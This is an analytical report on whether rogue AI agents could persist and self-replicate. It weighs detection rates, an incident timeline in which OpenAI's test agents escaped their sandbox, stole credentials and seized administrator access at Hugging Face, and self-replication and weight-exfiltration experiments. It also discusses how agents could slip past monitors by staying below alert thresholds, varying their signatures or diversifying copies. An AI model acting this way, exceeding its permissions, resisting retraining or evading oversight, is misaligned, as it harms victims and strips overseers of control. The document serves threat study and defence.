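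Criminals' tools show a similar pattern. According to TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack*, Google's researchers concluded that autonomous attack frameworks "currently trade stealth for velocity", though they expect stealthier ones. They found one such system on a server that its operator had left unsecured. Google also describes criminals stealing access to companies' AI models and running up fraudulent bills of more than $100,000 a day. Bills that large are hard to overlook, but in the worst cases losses reached $1 million before anyone cleaned up, which would take ten days at $100,000 a day.

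If an agent's risk of being stopped rises in proportion to its activity, patience lets it survive longer but doesn't let it do more. Suppose that each large transfer carries a 1-in-50 chance that somebody notices and stops the agent, and that nothing else puts it at risk. The agent will make about 50 transfers on average, whether it makes one a day or one a month. Persistence would add to the harm only if the agent could find less noticeable ways of gaining the same resources, or if its plans needed time more than activity.

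The result changes if some of those 50 transfers create copies that can make further copies. The population then grows as long as each copy leaves, on average, more than one successor before someone removes it. The Korea Times reports that Anthropic attaches essentially this condition to the slow botnet it describes, which keeps growing only if compromised devices infect enough others. On a closely monitored company network, an agent might be stopped after its first large transfer. A television box at home may be unmonitored, but it supplies very little computing power. The machines that would let an agent grow fastest tend to be expensive, so their owners have more reason to check what is running on them.

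The faster a population of agents grows, the more copies defenders must remove to contain it. Zhou and Freeman expect their kind of replicator to double within days. If a population would otherwise double every three days, defenders have to remove about 21% of the copies each day to keep the number steady. Removing 5% a day would almost certainly eliminate a single agent within three months, but it would barely slow this population. If doubling takes 30 days, removing 2.3% a day is enough, and ordinary repairs and replacements might account for some of that.

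On this point, Anthropic's researchers are closer to the weak sceptics than the public argument suggests. One form they imagine is a slow, distributed "digital slime mold" running on insecure machines, according to Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns*. They also advise people to prepare for replicators that are "here to stay". A weak sceptic could accept nearly all of this and disagree only about whether such a replicator would ever do serious damage.

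### Copies that fail together

People who worry about persistent adversaries reply to the exposure arithmetic by pointing out that there may be many copies of an agent. At a 5% daily risk, a single agent has only a 1% chance of lasting 90 days. But among 300 independent copies, three would survive on average, and the chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.99^300, or 95%. Futurism reports a warning from Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, that a rogue AI could copy itself to thousands of computers and that no one could then shut it down.

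Sceptics answer that copies with the same code and habits, and perhaps the same hosting company, wouldn't survive or fail independently. Suppose that, besides each copy's own risk, defenders have a 2% chance each day of finding something common to all the copies and using it to remove them all. The copies then have only a 16% chance of avoiding such a discovery for 90 days, so the chance that at least one survives falls from 95% to about 15%. Increasing the population from 300 to 3,000 raises it only to 16%.

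Variety would help the copies survive more than numbers would. If the 300 consisted of ten groups of 30 with nothing in common, and defenders had to discover each group separately, the chance that at least one copy survived would be about 35%.

It isn't clear how much real copies would differ from one another. Nolan reports that when small models in Anthropic's tests left notes for later copies, the success rate for setting up a working model rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. Notes can therefore make copies differ somewhat, but Bailey thinks this falls well short of malware that changes its own signature and behaviour. He tells Engadget that an AI botnet could do that only by retraining its models, which Anthropic didn't attempt.

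Notes also leave a record for investigators. The main message board from the July incident held more than 70,000 messages and files from less than a week, according to Techdirt, and METR used the agents' communications to work out what they had done. This would be harder if the messages were stored on machines belonging to strangers in several countries. Still, when copies share what they learn, defenders who find the shared notes may be able to learn about all the copies at once.

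The sceptics' calculation also assumes that defenders can act on what they find. The Kimwolf botnet had more than 1.8 million Android devices in 2025, according to Cybernews. Defenders who knew how to clean one of those devices would still have had to reach the rest, and most of the owners probably did not know anything was wrong.

### The facts in dispute

The two sides disagree about several things that people could, at least in principle, measure:

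- How likely defenders are to notice an agent on a given day. O'Reilly is thinking of company networks with some monitoring, while Anthropic's researchers are thinking of household devices that almost nobody watches.
- How small a model can be and still manage the whole process of replication, and how much useful work it could do on the hardware it is likely to reach.
- Whether an agent can pay for or steal computing power for months without a supplier, a victim or an investigator tracing it.
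- Whether one discovery would expose most of an agent's copies or only a few.
- Whether defenders, once they have found an agent, can remove its copies faster than the remaining ones replace them.
- Whether AI does more to help defenders find intruders and fix flaws than it does to help agents hide and break in.
- Whether the agents that last longest can also grow, or last only because they stay small.

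## How quickly autonomous agents are noticed

Sceptics expect an agent's continued activity to expose it. There are still few AI cases to test this against, so the best starting point is the records security companies have kept for years on human intruders.

### How long human intruders stay hidden

The median dwell time, the time between an intrusion and its detection, was 14 days in the cases that Google's incident-response business, Mandiant, investigated in 2025, according to its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026). Fixed Intel reports that the median fell from 146 days in 2015 to 10 days in 2023. The small rise since then is largely due to spies and to North Koreans who take remote IT jobs at foreign companies. Both groups had a median of 122 days. Intrusions that used BRICKSTORM, a stealthy piece of malware, lasted 393 days on average.

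If the chance of detection is the same every day, a median of 14 days implies a chance of about 4.8% a day, and a median of 122 days implies about 0.6%. At the higher rate, an intruder has roughly a 1% chance of staying hidden for 90 days. At the lower rate, the chance is 60%, and about one intruder in eight stays hidden for a year. Detection rates for human intruders therefore already cover most of the range over which sceptics and their opponents disagree.

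Some of the difference comes from what the intruders want. Ransomware gangs have to reveal themselves to collect a ransom, and in 44% of ransomware cases the victim first heard of the intrusion from the attacker. Across all of Mandiant's cases, attackers announced themselves 14% of the time, victims found the evidence themselves 52% of the time, and outsiders alerted them in the remaining 34%. The median time to detection was 25 days when an outsider raised the alarm and nine when the victim did. Ransomware cases that end quickly shorten the 14-day figure, so it is probably too short a baseline for an agent with no reason to announce itself.

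The intruders who last longest often settle on network equipment that cannot run standard detection software. This equipment also has very little storage, which leaves investigators with few traces to examine (Kutscher, 2026, *M-Trends 2026*). The lack of storage would also leave little room for a language model, so an agent could keep a foothold on such a device but would have to do its reasoning elsewhere, probably on larger machines that defenders are more likely to monitor.

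Nearly all of this evidence is about people. Kutscher says Mandiant does not regard 2025 as the year when breaches resulted directly from AI, although attackers were using AI tools by then.

### What gave the AI agents away

In the AI cases with usable dates, some agents were working for attackers, and others were taking part in a developer's own tests or training.

| Case | Began | Noticed | Stopped | What gave it away |
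|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba-affiliated agent mining cryptocurrency | During training, 2025 | During training | Unclear | Firewall alerts about network traffic |
| Espionage campaign using Claude | By September 2025 | September 2025 | Within about ten days | Unusual automated activity on accounts |
| Claude's break-ins during Anthropic's tests | April 2026 | After 21 July | Probably before anyone noticed | An audit, prompted by OpenAI's disclosure |
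| OpenAI agents' message board | 12 May 2026 | Late May, 27 June and 5 July | 5 July, but back by 8 July | Staff observation, a network scan and an outage |
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | 10–11 July 2026 | By 13 July | 13 July | Several security signals taken together |
| OpenAI agents back in OpenAI's own systems | 13 July 2026 | 19 July | From 19 July | Unusual use of credentials |
| Intrusions into Taiwanese government bodies | Early July 2026 | July | After four days | Government monitoring, and files the attackers left exposed |
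| Claude's false tip to the police | July 2026 | About two months later | A single action | Anthropic's later review |

Detection took from about two days to about three months, much as it does for human intruders. But "noticed" can mean several things here, and these differed widely in the OpenAI incident.

### From the first note to the shutdown

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report that OpenAI published alongside it give most of this sequence:

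- 12 May: During a training run, an agent left a note in a shared software repository asking other agents for a missing file. Others began to find such notes the next day.
- 26 May: Agents reached the internet in ways OpenAI had not intended. At about the same time, a team inside the company saw an agent using the message board and some cases of forbidden internet access.
- 26 June: Agents gained administrator access to the repository.
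- 27 June: A monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to the ExploitGym hacking test and to the message board, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.
- 4–5 July: The agents' traffic became so heavy that the repository stopped working. Responders discovered the administrator-level compromise, took the repository offline and revoked the agents' credentials.
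- 6–7 July: OpenAI brought a rebuilt repository online and restarted its hacking tests.
- 8 July: Agents reached the internet again just after midnight, and set up a new message board that afternoon.
- 10 July: An agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials exposed in public and shared them with the others.
- 11–12 July: Agents ran their own commands on a Hugging Face server. In under 13 hours they went from there to administrator-level access across several groups of servers.
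- 13 July: Hugging Face's security team cut off the agents' network access, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. By then the agents had run code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The same day, agents regained administrator access to OpenAI's own repository.
- 16–17 July: Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI got in touch as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected its data.
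- 19 July: An alert at 12:03 UTC flagged unusual activity involving credentials at OpenAI. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37.
- 20–21 July: OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, realised that its own agents were responsible, and said so publicly.
- 23–29 July: OpenAI shut down the work that used this family of models, then found and stopped one more version on 29 July.

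OpenAI's staff saw the message board about two weeks after the first note. The alert that Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) highlights came after 46 days, the first clean-up after 54 and the shutdown after 68. The activity was detected more than once, but it took longer for anyone who could stop the tests to understand it. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for the July response did not know about the message board or see why messages between agents mattered. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) adds that the company did not know about the breach at Hugging Face until a week after it happened.

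The clean-up in early July is the closest the record comes to a test of whether agents can recover from a countermeasure. Fortune (2026) described it as an attempt to stop the agents' messaging that did not entirely succeed. OpenAI's later account makes it a weaker test, because responders wiped the message board only as a side effect of repairing a compromised repository. The company then restarted its tests with agents whose model had undergone training while the earlier board was in use, so the wipe could not have removed any habits the model had learned then.

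The agents were back on the internet within about a day of the restart. They may not have known about the clean-up, since new agents facing the same impossible tasks could have looked for a way out and found one. The episode is good evidence that a partial clean-up fails if it leaves the cause in place, but much weaker evidence about how agents would do against responders who knew what they were looking for.

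Once OpenAI understood, it could block the test, shut down the model and lock away its weights, because the agents depended entirely on its computers. But in the five and a half hours between the alert and the first shutdowns on 19 July, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. Agents running on a different unreleased model also found material that earlier agents had left behind, and used it to regain administrator access to the repository. OpenAI controlled every machine and still needed ten days to find the last running version, so copies on strangers' machines would presumably take longer to find.

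OpenAI says that its current monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The alert would have come around 10 July, roughly two days after the message board returned. This estimate may be generous, because OpenAI improved its monitoring with hindsight from this incident. It also applies only where the defender can read the agent's reasoning, which nobody trying to catch a self-hosting agent could do.

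### Who was in a position to notice

Hugging Face had to find the intruders from the outside, and it did so in less than two and a half days, far faster than Mandiant's median of 14 days. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits a system that uses language models to sort security alerts, and says that connecting several signals revealed the compromise. The company could have found the intruders even sooner, because, according to noze, several layers of its defences produced warnings during the attack that nobody raised in priority. Much of the activity fell on a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

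This is the best evidence for the sceptics' view, because the victim caught the agents quickly without access to their reasoning. But it is only one victim, and Hugging Face was unusually well equipped. It is an AI company with the staff and hardware to run its own models, which it used to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days.

Anthropic, the model provider, noticed the espionage campaign that used Claude. *Detecting Offensive Cyber Agents* (Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues, 2026) dates the discovery to September 2025. Each target could see only the attack on its own network, while Anthropic could see the accounts behind all the attacks. Anthropic said it spent ten days mapping the operation and closed accounts as it identified them. It announced the campaign in November, so other defenders waited about two months for the details.

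A model provider may see only part of an operation if attackers use several models. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite a compromise of Mexican government bodies and water utilities, which researchers discovered in February 2026. The attackers used both Claude and OpenAI's models, so neither company could have seen the whole operation from its own records. If an agent hosted its own model, no model provider would see its activity, and victims, hosting companies and outside researchers would be left to notice it.

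The Taiwanese case shows that outside researchers can uncover an attack by autonomous agents, but may not report it until weeks later. On 12 August, the Israeli security company Dream reported a hacking campaign against an unnamed Asian government, which the Financial Times identified as Taiwan's. According to Tom's Hardware, the attack ran for four days at the beginning of July, with up to eight agents working in parallel. They mapped 21 government systems, compromised at least 85 user accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. The campaign also reached the nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies.

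Dream found the operation because the people running it had been careless with their own files. Its evidence came from an online archive of 1,395 files that it came across while tracking hackers more generally. Taiwan's government had noticed something independently. The Straits Times' *Taiwan says it was targeted in AI-driven hacking campaign in July* reports that the digital ministry's monitoring units detected an abnormal attack in July, and that a national security institute began issuing warnings on 20 July. If Dream's dates are right, the agents had probably finished about two weeks before the warnings went out. The ministry says the affected bodies have dealt with the incident.

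Sources disagree about how autonomous these agents were. *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* (2026) reports that Kenny Huang, who chairs the Taiwan Network Information Center, believes this is the first disclosed case of a fully automated attack on a government. The ministry found a mixture of manual work and AI agents. In SC Media's *Taiwan confirms AI-assisted cyberattack on government systems*, Kevin Surace, who runs the security company TokenCore, says he would call it "near-autonomous" because people chose the targets, set the objectives and assembled the software. His description seems the fairest, and it means that a person may have exposed the archive by mistake, which an agent working alone would not necessarily have done.

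### Agents that did very little

The cases that nobody noticed for months involved much less activity against any one target. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic reported that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites. In one July case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police site. The tip was marked as spam, and about two months passed before Anthropic found it and told the police, who called the delay unacceptable. A single form submission among many gives a defender almost no evidence to investigate. Claude's break-ins during Anthropic's security tests also went unnoticed for up to three months.

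In these cases, the agents that did least stayed hidden longest, which fits the claim that activity leads to detection. But two of the three organisations that Claude broke into had not noticed. Break-ins are serious, so these cases also count against the stronger claim, which sceptics sometimes seem to make, that anything serious an agent does will attract attention.

Even conspicuous activity can be hard to interpret. *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper by researchers affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba, describes an agent that diverted computing power to cryptocurrency mining during training. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged the traffic, which the team at first took for a conventional security problem. The alerts recurred, and the researchers identified the agent as the source only after they matched the alert times to its training records. A victim without those records might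 have kept looking for a human hacker.

### Counting actions instead of days

Agents work much faster than people, so comparing their dwell times in days can be misleading. According to noze, Hugging Face reconstructed 7,677 actions from 11 July alone, or more than five a minute, and about 12,700 from the whole weekend between 11 July and the end of the attack. A human intruder taking 100 actions a day, a figure chosen for illustration, would need about 127 days to do as much, which is close to Mandiant's median for espionage. Measured by actions, the agents in this attack were not caught unusually early.

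The agents' speed shortens the time in which detection is useful. Hugging Face was quick by ordinary standards, but the agents had needed less than 13 hours to spread from a single process to several groups of servers. A defender who responds on the second day may end the intrusion without preventing most of its damage. Detection within days would still strongly limit persistence, because an agent that lasts only days cannot carry out a plan that takes months.

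Many detection systems look for unusual bursts of activity, so an agent that stayed below the level that triggers an alert could take many more actions in total than one that rushed. Slowing down would not have this benefit if every action carried the same risk of detection. Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect agents to be able to operate below such thresholds. If they are right, slowing down would increase both how long an agent lasts and how much it can do.

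The July agents showed little of this patience overall. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. But the agents at OpenAI were so active that they knocked out the repository holding their own message board, and that outage led to the clean-up. They also kept using one outside storage account, which appeared in both companies' investigations and helped connect them.

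Later agents will probably be harder to spot. Security software often relies on signatures, which are recognisable traces of known malware or methods. A conventional worm or botnet behaves the same way on every machine, so one signature can expose every copy. Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect agents to vary their code and tactics much more, so signatures would be harder to establish and would go out of date sooner. An agent could also examine files on the compromised machine and send back only the useful parts, which would leave less traffic to notice.

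Hostile agents may also become harder to notice as companies give their own AI agents access to internal systems. Rapid automated activity overnight becomes normal, and a hostile agent can look like one of the company's own. This is partly why Mittelsteadt and colleagues recommend that legitimate agents carry identifiers when they connect to critical infrastructure. An agent without one would stand out, at least until attackers learned to steal or imitate the identifiers.

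If agents attack thousands of organisations at once, defenders may also receive more warnings than they can investigate, and they already misjudge some of the warnings they get. OpenAI in June and Hugging Face in July both had signals, but someone had to decide which ones mattered. AI could help with that. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite research suggesting that even modest improvements in detection could sharply reduce an attacker's chance of success. They also acknowledge that no one knows much about what hostile agents look like on a network. Their forecast that agents will be harder to detect is plausible, but it comes mostly from reasoning about what agents could do, and the July agents did not behave that way.

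### The cases nobody has found

Mandiant's data includes dwell times only for intruders that somebody eventually noticed. If defenders found half of all intruders after about two weeks and never found the other half, the published median would still be about two weeks. Old intrusions are also hard to date, because many organisations keep their logs for only 90 days. A victim that discovers a BRICKSTORM intrusion after a year may no longer be able to tell how it began.

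The problem is worse for AI agents, because capable ones have not existed for long. If a group of agents all broke in on 1 September 2026 and were as hard to find as human spies, with a true median dwell time of 122 days, defenders would have found about 42% of them by 5 December. The median dwell time among those found would be about 41 days. Anyone who judged agents by the known cases would wrongly conclude that they were much easier to catch than spies. Studying the known cases more carefully cannot correct this, because the agents that take longer to find are not yet among them.

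A developer's own records are one way to avoid this problem, because they list what agents did whether or not a victim noticed. Anthropic's audit is useful because it drew on such records and so avoids the bias that affects nearly every other case in the table. It identified only three organisations, however, and those intrusions were brief, so it can't be used to estimate a detection rate. The investigation of OpenAI's agents had a similar advantage, although METR notes that its data missed a small part of the communication between the agents.

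Audits of this kind cannot reach agents that run on other people's computers. For those, Mittelsteadt and colleagues recommend honeypots, which are decoy systems built to attract intruders. Because nobody has a legitimate reason to use a honeypot, almost any activity on one is suspicious, including activity that would pass unnoticed on a busy company network. The researchers suggest that organisations which already run honeypots start recording visits by agents. The results would show roughly how many agents are looking for easy targets, though the count could miss agents careful enough to recognise a decoy.

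## The hardware and hosting an agent needs

The most direct way to stop a detected agent is to cut off its inference. A developer or model provider can do this to agents that depend on it, but a self-hosting agent with copies in many places cannot be shut down from any single point. Such an agent must still find machines that can run its model, and experiments so far suggest that this is the hardest part of operating independently.

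### Agents on their developer's computers

A developer controls every machine that a lab-internal agent runs on, so it can stop the agent quickly. OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that a central system can now stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. On their busiest day at Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents together took a little over five actions a minute. At that pace, they could have taken about three more actions in those 35 seconds.

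The 35 seconds begin only when someone gives the order, so the figure is good evidence that OpenAI can quickly stop an agent it has already identified. In July, identifying the agents was the slowest step. On 19 July, OpenAI took five and a half hours to get from an alert to the first shutdowns, then ten days to find the last version of the model still running. A halt also stops only the model, so ordinary programs that an agent has started on other machines keep running, and passwords it has copied keep working until somebody changes them.

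A halt would come too late if the agent had already sent its weights somewhere else, but the size of the leading models makes sending them difficult. A model with 5 trillion parameters takes up about 2.5 terabytes even when compressed to 4 bits per parameter. Sending that over a connection of one gigabit per second would take five and a half hours. If the developer capped outgoing traffic at 10 megabits per second, it would take 23 days. To run the copy, the agent would need at least 32 data-centre processors with 80 gigabytes (GB) of memory each, and their owner would very likely notice them being used.

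Models have tried to copy their weights out in experiments designed to provoke it. Air and colleagues cite 2024 work by Ryan Greenblatt and others, in which Claude 3 Opus tried this in 35–80% of trials after training on documents saying its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests, compared with 0.5% in the comparison group. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that, as of December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute had no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously. The tendency seems to need a particular trigger, at least in the models of that time.

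### Agents that use a hosted model

A provider can stop an agent that depends on its model API by closing the agent's account or cancelling its key. If the agent stole the key, the rightful owner can cancel it too. The agent's other software may keep running, but the agent can't reason without access to the model.

Such an agent can still make copies of itself. *Personality self-replicators* describes agents that copy their prompts, memory and surrounding software, and contrasts them with the more familiar worry about a model that copies its own weights. Each copy queries a model that a company hosts. A million tokens of instructions and notes take up only about 4 megabytes, which almost any computer can store and an ordinary home connection can send in seconds.

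This is therefore the easiest kind of agent to copy, but the copies may also be the easiest to remove all at once. They send similar instructions to the same provider, so once the provider finds one, it can search its records for the others. A thousand copies on a thousand computers would stop working if one company closed their accounts, even if the computers' owners did nothing.

*Personality self-replicators* also discusses Moltbunker, a project that advertises a network with no central gatekeeper, on which agents could deploy copies of themselves. The author suspects that Moltbunker is a cryptocurrency scam, but finds it plausible that a similar project will work within about a year. Even then, the network would host only the agent's software, so the company behind the model could still cut the agent off.

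An agent could reduce its dependence on one company by using several. Suppose it has accounts with three providers, each has an even chance of closing its account in any given week, and the agent replaces its losses before the next week begins. It would last eight weeks on average, compared with two with a single account. The advantage shrinks if the providers tell one another what they find, and disappears if only one of them offers a model good enough for the agent's task.

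That last condition is becoming less likely to hold, because any company with the right hardware can host an open-weight model. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that the recent open-weight models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that have made Anthropic's models profitable. Fireworks, a hosting company, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice what OpenAI's service for developers handled at the end of March. An agent that used a million tokens a day would account for about one in every 40 million tokens Fireworks processes.

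Provider cut-off therefore works best against agents that need one of the very best models, which only a few companies offer. An agent that can manage with an open-weight model has many more hosts to choose from. Each host can still close the agent's account, but may have less reason to monitor it closely and fewer staff to do so.

### What running a model takes

A self-hosting agent does not need a provider. In most of the successful runs in the Palisade Research study by Air and colleagues, the agent copied the weights directly to the new machine, and the copy needed nothing from outside after that. In a smaller number of runs, the agent downloaded the weights from Hugging Face instead, which would leave a record with an outside company.

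This independence means the agent needs more memory, runs more slowly and takes longer to transfer. A model's size is its number of parameters multiplied by the space each one takes up. At 4 bits per parameter, a model with 26 billion parameters takes up 104 billion bits, or 13 GB. Developers often release models at 16 bits per parameter, and compressing them to 4 bits usually loses a little quality. To run at a reasonable speed, the whole model has to fit in memory, along with working space that grows with the length of the text it is handling.

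A cheap television box has at most 4 GB of memory. In their October 2026 study for Anthropic, Zhou and Freeman therefore divided a 26-billion-parameter Google model, Gemma4-26B-A4B, among 15 boxes that cost about $55 each. According to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026), each box held two of the model's layers, the successive stages of its calculation. Every token had to pass through all 15 boxes. If each box were online 95% of the time, independently of the others, all 15 would be online at once only 46% of the time. Spare boxes would solve this, but the agent would have to find and keep them too.

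Together, the boxes produced 0.39 tokens per second, or about 34,000 a day, so a million-token task would take a month. They are slow largely because a computer has to read every parameter it uses from memory each time it produces a token. Gemma4-26B-A4B uses only about 4 billion of its 26 billion parameters for each token, but the computers still have to read 2 GB, and the result then has to pass between boxes over the network. The test boxes shared a local network, and boxes in different homes would be slower.

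Anthropic estimates that Gemma4-26B-A4B, running at the boxes' speed, would need 71 to 150 hours to get a model running on a new host, according to Tom's Hardware. At 0.39 tokens per second, that is roughly 100,000 to 210,000 tokens, so a million tokens would be enough for about five to ten installations.

An agent this slow gives defenders much more time. Mandiant's median dwell time for human intruders was 14 days. In that time the 15 boxes would produce about 470,000 tokens, less than half of what the million-token task needs. The agent might well have longer on television boxes that nobody monitors. But if its plan takes months of computing, it has to survive months of reboots, replacements and changed passwords, and the owner may unplug the box.

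How long copying takes depends on the size of the file and the connection:

| What the agent copies | Approximate size | At 10 megabits per second | At 1 gigabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| A million tokens of prompts and notes | 4 megabytes | 3 seconds | Less than a second |
| A 26-billion-parameter model at 4 bits | 13 GB | 3 hours | 2 minutes |
| The larger model in Palisade's study | 119 GB | 26 hours | 16 minutes |
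| GLM-5.2, the model that spread in Anthropic's test | 1,000 GB | 9 days | 2 hours |

Home connections often upload data much more slowly than they download it, so an agent on household devices would usually be closer to the slower column. An agent in a data centre would be closer to the faster column. Transfer time hardly matters there, but someone is more likely to be measuring the traffic.

### What two million television boxes would add up to

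A large number of infected devices could partly make up for slow hardware. Anthropic imagined a network as large as the Kimwolf botnet at its peak, when it had infected more than two million devices. Working in groups of 15, that many devices could run about 133,000 copies of Gemma4-26B-A4B. Anthropic estimated that the copies' combined output would match that of about 40 Nvidia H100 data-centre graphics processors, according to Tom's Hardware.

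That is very little for two million devices. Air and colleagues put the price of renting two H100s at $5 to $8 an hour, so 40 H100s would cost $100 to $160 an hour, which a small company could afford. The comparison also overstates what the devices can do, because 133,000 slow copies can work on 133,000 separate tasks but cannot finish any one of them sooner. If each step depends on the last, a million-token task still takes a month. The fleet would suit an attacker who wanted to try something simple against many targets, but it would be nearly useless for a complicated intrusion that had to respond to defenders within hours.

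Tom's Hardware also objects that infecting two million devices would take around 6,300 years of agents' working time, even at the fastest set-up speed. This objection is weaker because the agents would work in parallel. Going from one group of 15 boxes to 133,000 groups takes 17 doublings. If each group needed 71 to 150 hours to set up another, growth to that size would take 50 to 106 days. This assumes that no attempt fails, nobody removes any boxes, and the agent works out the installation once for each group and then repeats it on all 15 boxes. If it had to reason through each box separately, setting up one new group would take six weeks to three months, and ordinary repairs and replacements alone might stop the network from growing.

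### From separate steps to working copies

To host itself, an agent must also get its model onto new machines, and researchers first tested the parts of that process separately. RepliBench, which the UK AI Security Institute introduced in 2025, has 86 tasks that cover obtaining resources, getting weights out of a developer's systems, copying onto new computers and staying there. Air and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, given ten tries, had a better than even chance of success on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. If the tries were independent, a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten would correspond to a chance of less than 7% on each try.

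The institute warned that a model that passed every separate task might still fail to replicate from start to finish. Transformer reports that models' scores on the institute's replication tests rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years. At the end of 2025, the institute still thought models were unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions.

Pan and colleagues at Fudan University tested the copying step by itself. Their agent, running on the open-weight model Qwen2.5-32B, produced a working copy in 70% of trials, but the researchers had already given it access to the destination. An earlier study by the same group used larger models. *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?* argues that the system in that study did not meet METR's threshold for autonomous replication and adaptation, although it copied its weights and surrounding software and adjusted its approach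 when it met errors.

In May 2026, Air and colleagues combined the copying with a break-in. Their targets were servers running small web applications, each with one planted flaw and none of the defences a real company would normally have. The applications also stored login details for the server itself, which real ones rarely do, and the prompt included the target's location. A run counted as a success only if the copied model answered questions on the new machine.

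In the study's best-known result, success rose from 6% with Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, to 81% with Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Almost all of the improvement came from moving 119 GB of weights to another machine and running them there more reliably, rather than from better hacking. Opus 4 took full control of the server in all 36 of its runs but produced a working copy in only two, while Opus 4.6 took control in 35 of 36 and produced a working copy in 29. Moving and running weights is ordinary system administration, which AI companies want their models to do well for customers, so this skill will probably keep improving whether or not anyone is thinking about replication. On a well-defended server, breaking in might be the difficult part.

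The percentages leave out runs in which the model refused the task. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of its 82 runs, so its success rate falls from 33% to 15% if refusals count as failures. Opus 4.6 refused in 4 of its 40 runs, so its rate falls from 81% to 73%. Refusals give much less protection with an open-weight model, because anyone who has the weights can retrain it. Chris Canal of EquiStamp told Engadget that people have many ideas for stopping an open-weight model from acting as a worm, but "nothing robust so far".

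Copies could also make further copies. The Palisade team started the open-weight Qwen3.6-27B on a rented machine in Canada with a single prompt. The model broke into a prepared server in the United States, set up a copy there and launched it. That copy did the same to a server in Finland, and the copy in Finland did the same to one in India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help, and the researchers then stopped it.

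The chain is good evidence that this can happen, but not that it would happen often. Qwen3.6-27B made a single copy in 33% of runs, and at that rate it would succeed three times in a row in about one of every 28 attempts. The larger Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded in 19% of runs against the first target, 9% against the second and 6% against the third. The later targets had different flaws, so the decline does not necessarily mean that the copies had become less able.

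If each copy had only one attempt at such rates, the population would soon die out. At 6%, a copy would need about 17 attempts on average to replace itself once. That might not matter much if nobody were watching, because each successful copy took 30 to 60 minutes, and 17 attempts of that length would fit into a day. On a monitored network, each failed attempt would give defenders another chance to notice.

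Air and colleagues argue that copies made this quickly would outpace human responders, and they compare the 30 to 60 minutes with an earlier Mandiant figure, a median of 10 days to detect an intrusion. The comparison is fair only if another suitable machine is always available. Each of their targets needed a powerful graphics processor and enough disk space for the weights, and few servers on the internet have either a suitable processor or an exploitable flaw, let alone both. The researchers think finding such servers is probably the main obstacle to replication in the real world.

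### Doing without a powerful machine at every step

An agent needs fewer powerful machines if its copies can share them. The University of Toronto worm that Guan and colleagues described in June 2026 ran an open-weight model on the graphics processors of computers it had taken over. It needed no model provider, so Clark's description of such viruses as "self-sustaining" in *Import AI 467* was fair on the test network.

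Sharing a model has the same weakness as the botnet design that Bailey described to Engadget, because most infected machines depend on the few that can run the model. Switching off those few would leave the rest without a model, at least until the worm reached another machine that could run it. Palisade's copies did not have this weakness because each was self-contained.

Zhou and Freeman asked whether an agent could manage without data-centre processors altogether. A medium-sized model ran on the television boxes, which are very weak hardware, and a small model handled installation on most of the hardware types they tried. They used GLM-5.2, which has 744 billion parameters, for the spread itself. It reached all eight emulated Android devices in four of five trials and seven in the other.

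GLM-5.2 succeeded in 39 of 40 installations of Llama 3.1 8B, a model with about a hundredth as many parameters, though the devices required no login. GLM-5.2 behaved more like an API-dependent agent than a self-hosting one, since switching off the separate server it ran on would have ended the spread on all eight devices. The smaller models in the study could ask a larger one for help, but Tom's Hardware reports that they could not make meaningful use of this option.

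The experiment has so far shown that the boxes can run a model and that a much larger model can do the spreading, but no model has yet done the spreading while running on the boxes. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) quotes the researchers as saying, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator."

### Capable enough and small enough

An agent can spread through a given kind of machine only if some model is both good enough to manage the whole process and small enough to run there. Anthropic calls these limits a floor and a ceiling, and La Nouvelle Tribune quotes its conclusion that for now they do not cross. Three pieces of evidence from very different machines give an idea of the distance:

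| Model | Where it ran | Tokens per second | Time for a million tokens | Evidence of ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 1 billion parameters | A small computer with 4 GB of memory | 13 | 21 hours | Six of eight simple checks passed |
| Gemma4-26B-A4B | 15 television boxes | 0.39 | 30 days | Some steps of replication, but not the whole process |
| GLM-5, 744 billion parameters | A desktop Mac with 512 GB of memory | 15 | 18 hours | Its successor, GLM-5.2, completed Anthropic's test |

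Saxton ran the smallest of these models on a cheap board that was already controlling the lights at home. The model generated text more than 30 times as fast as Anthropic's 15 boxes and followed simple instructions well. But when Saxton asked for a garage light that was not on its list of permitted devices, the model tried to switch the light on instead of refusing. A version with 4 billion parameters would probably have passed this test, but it did not fit in the board's spare memory.

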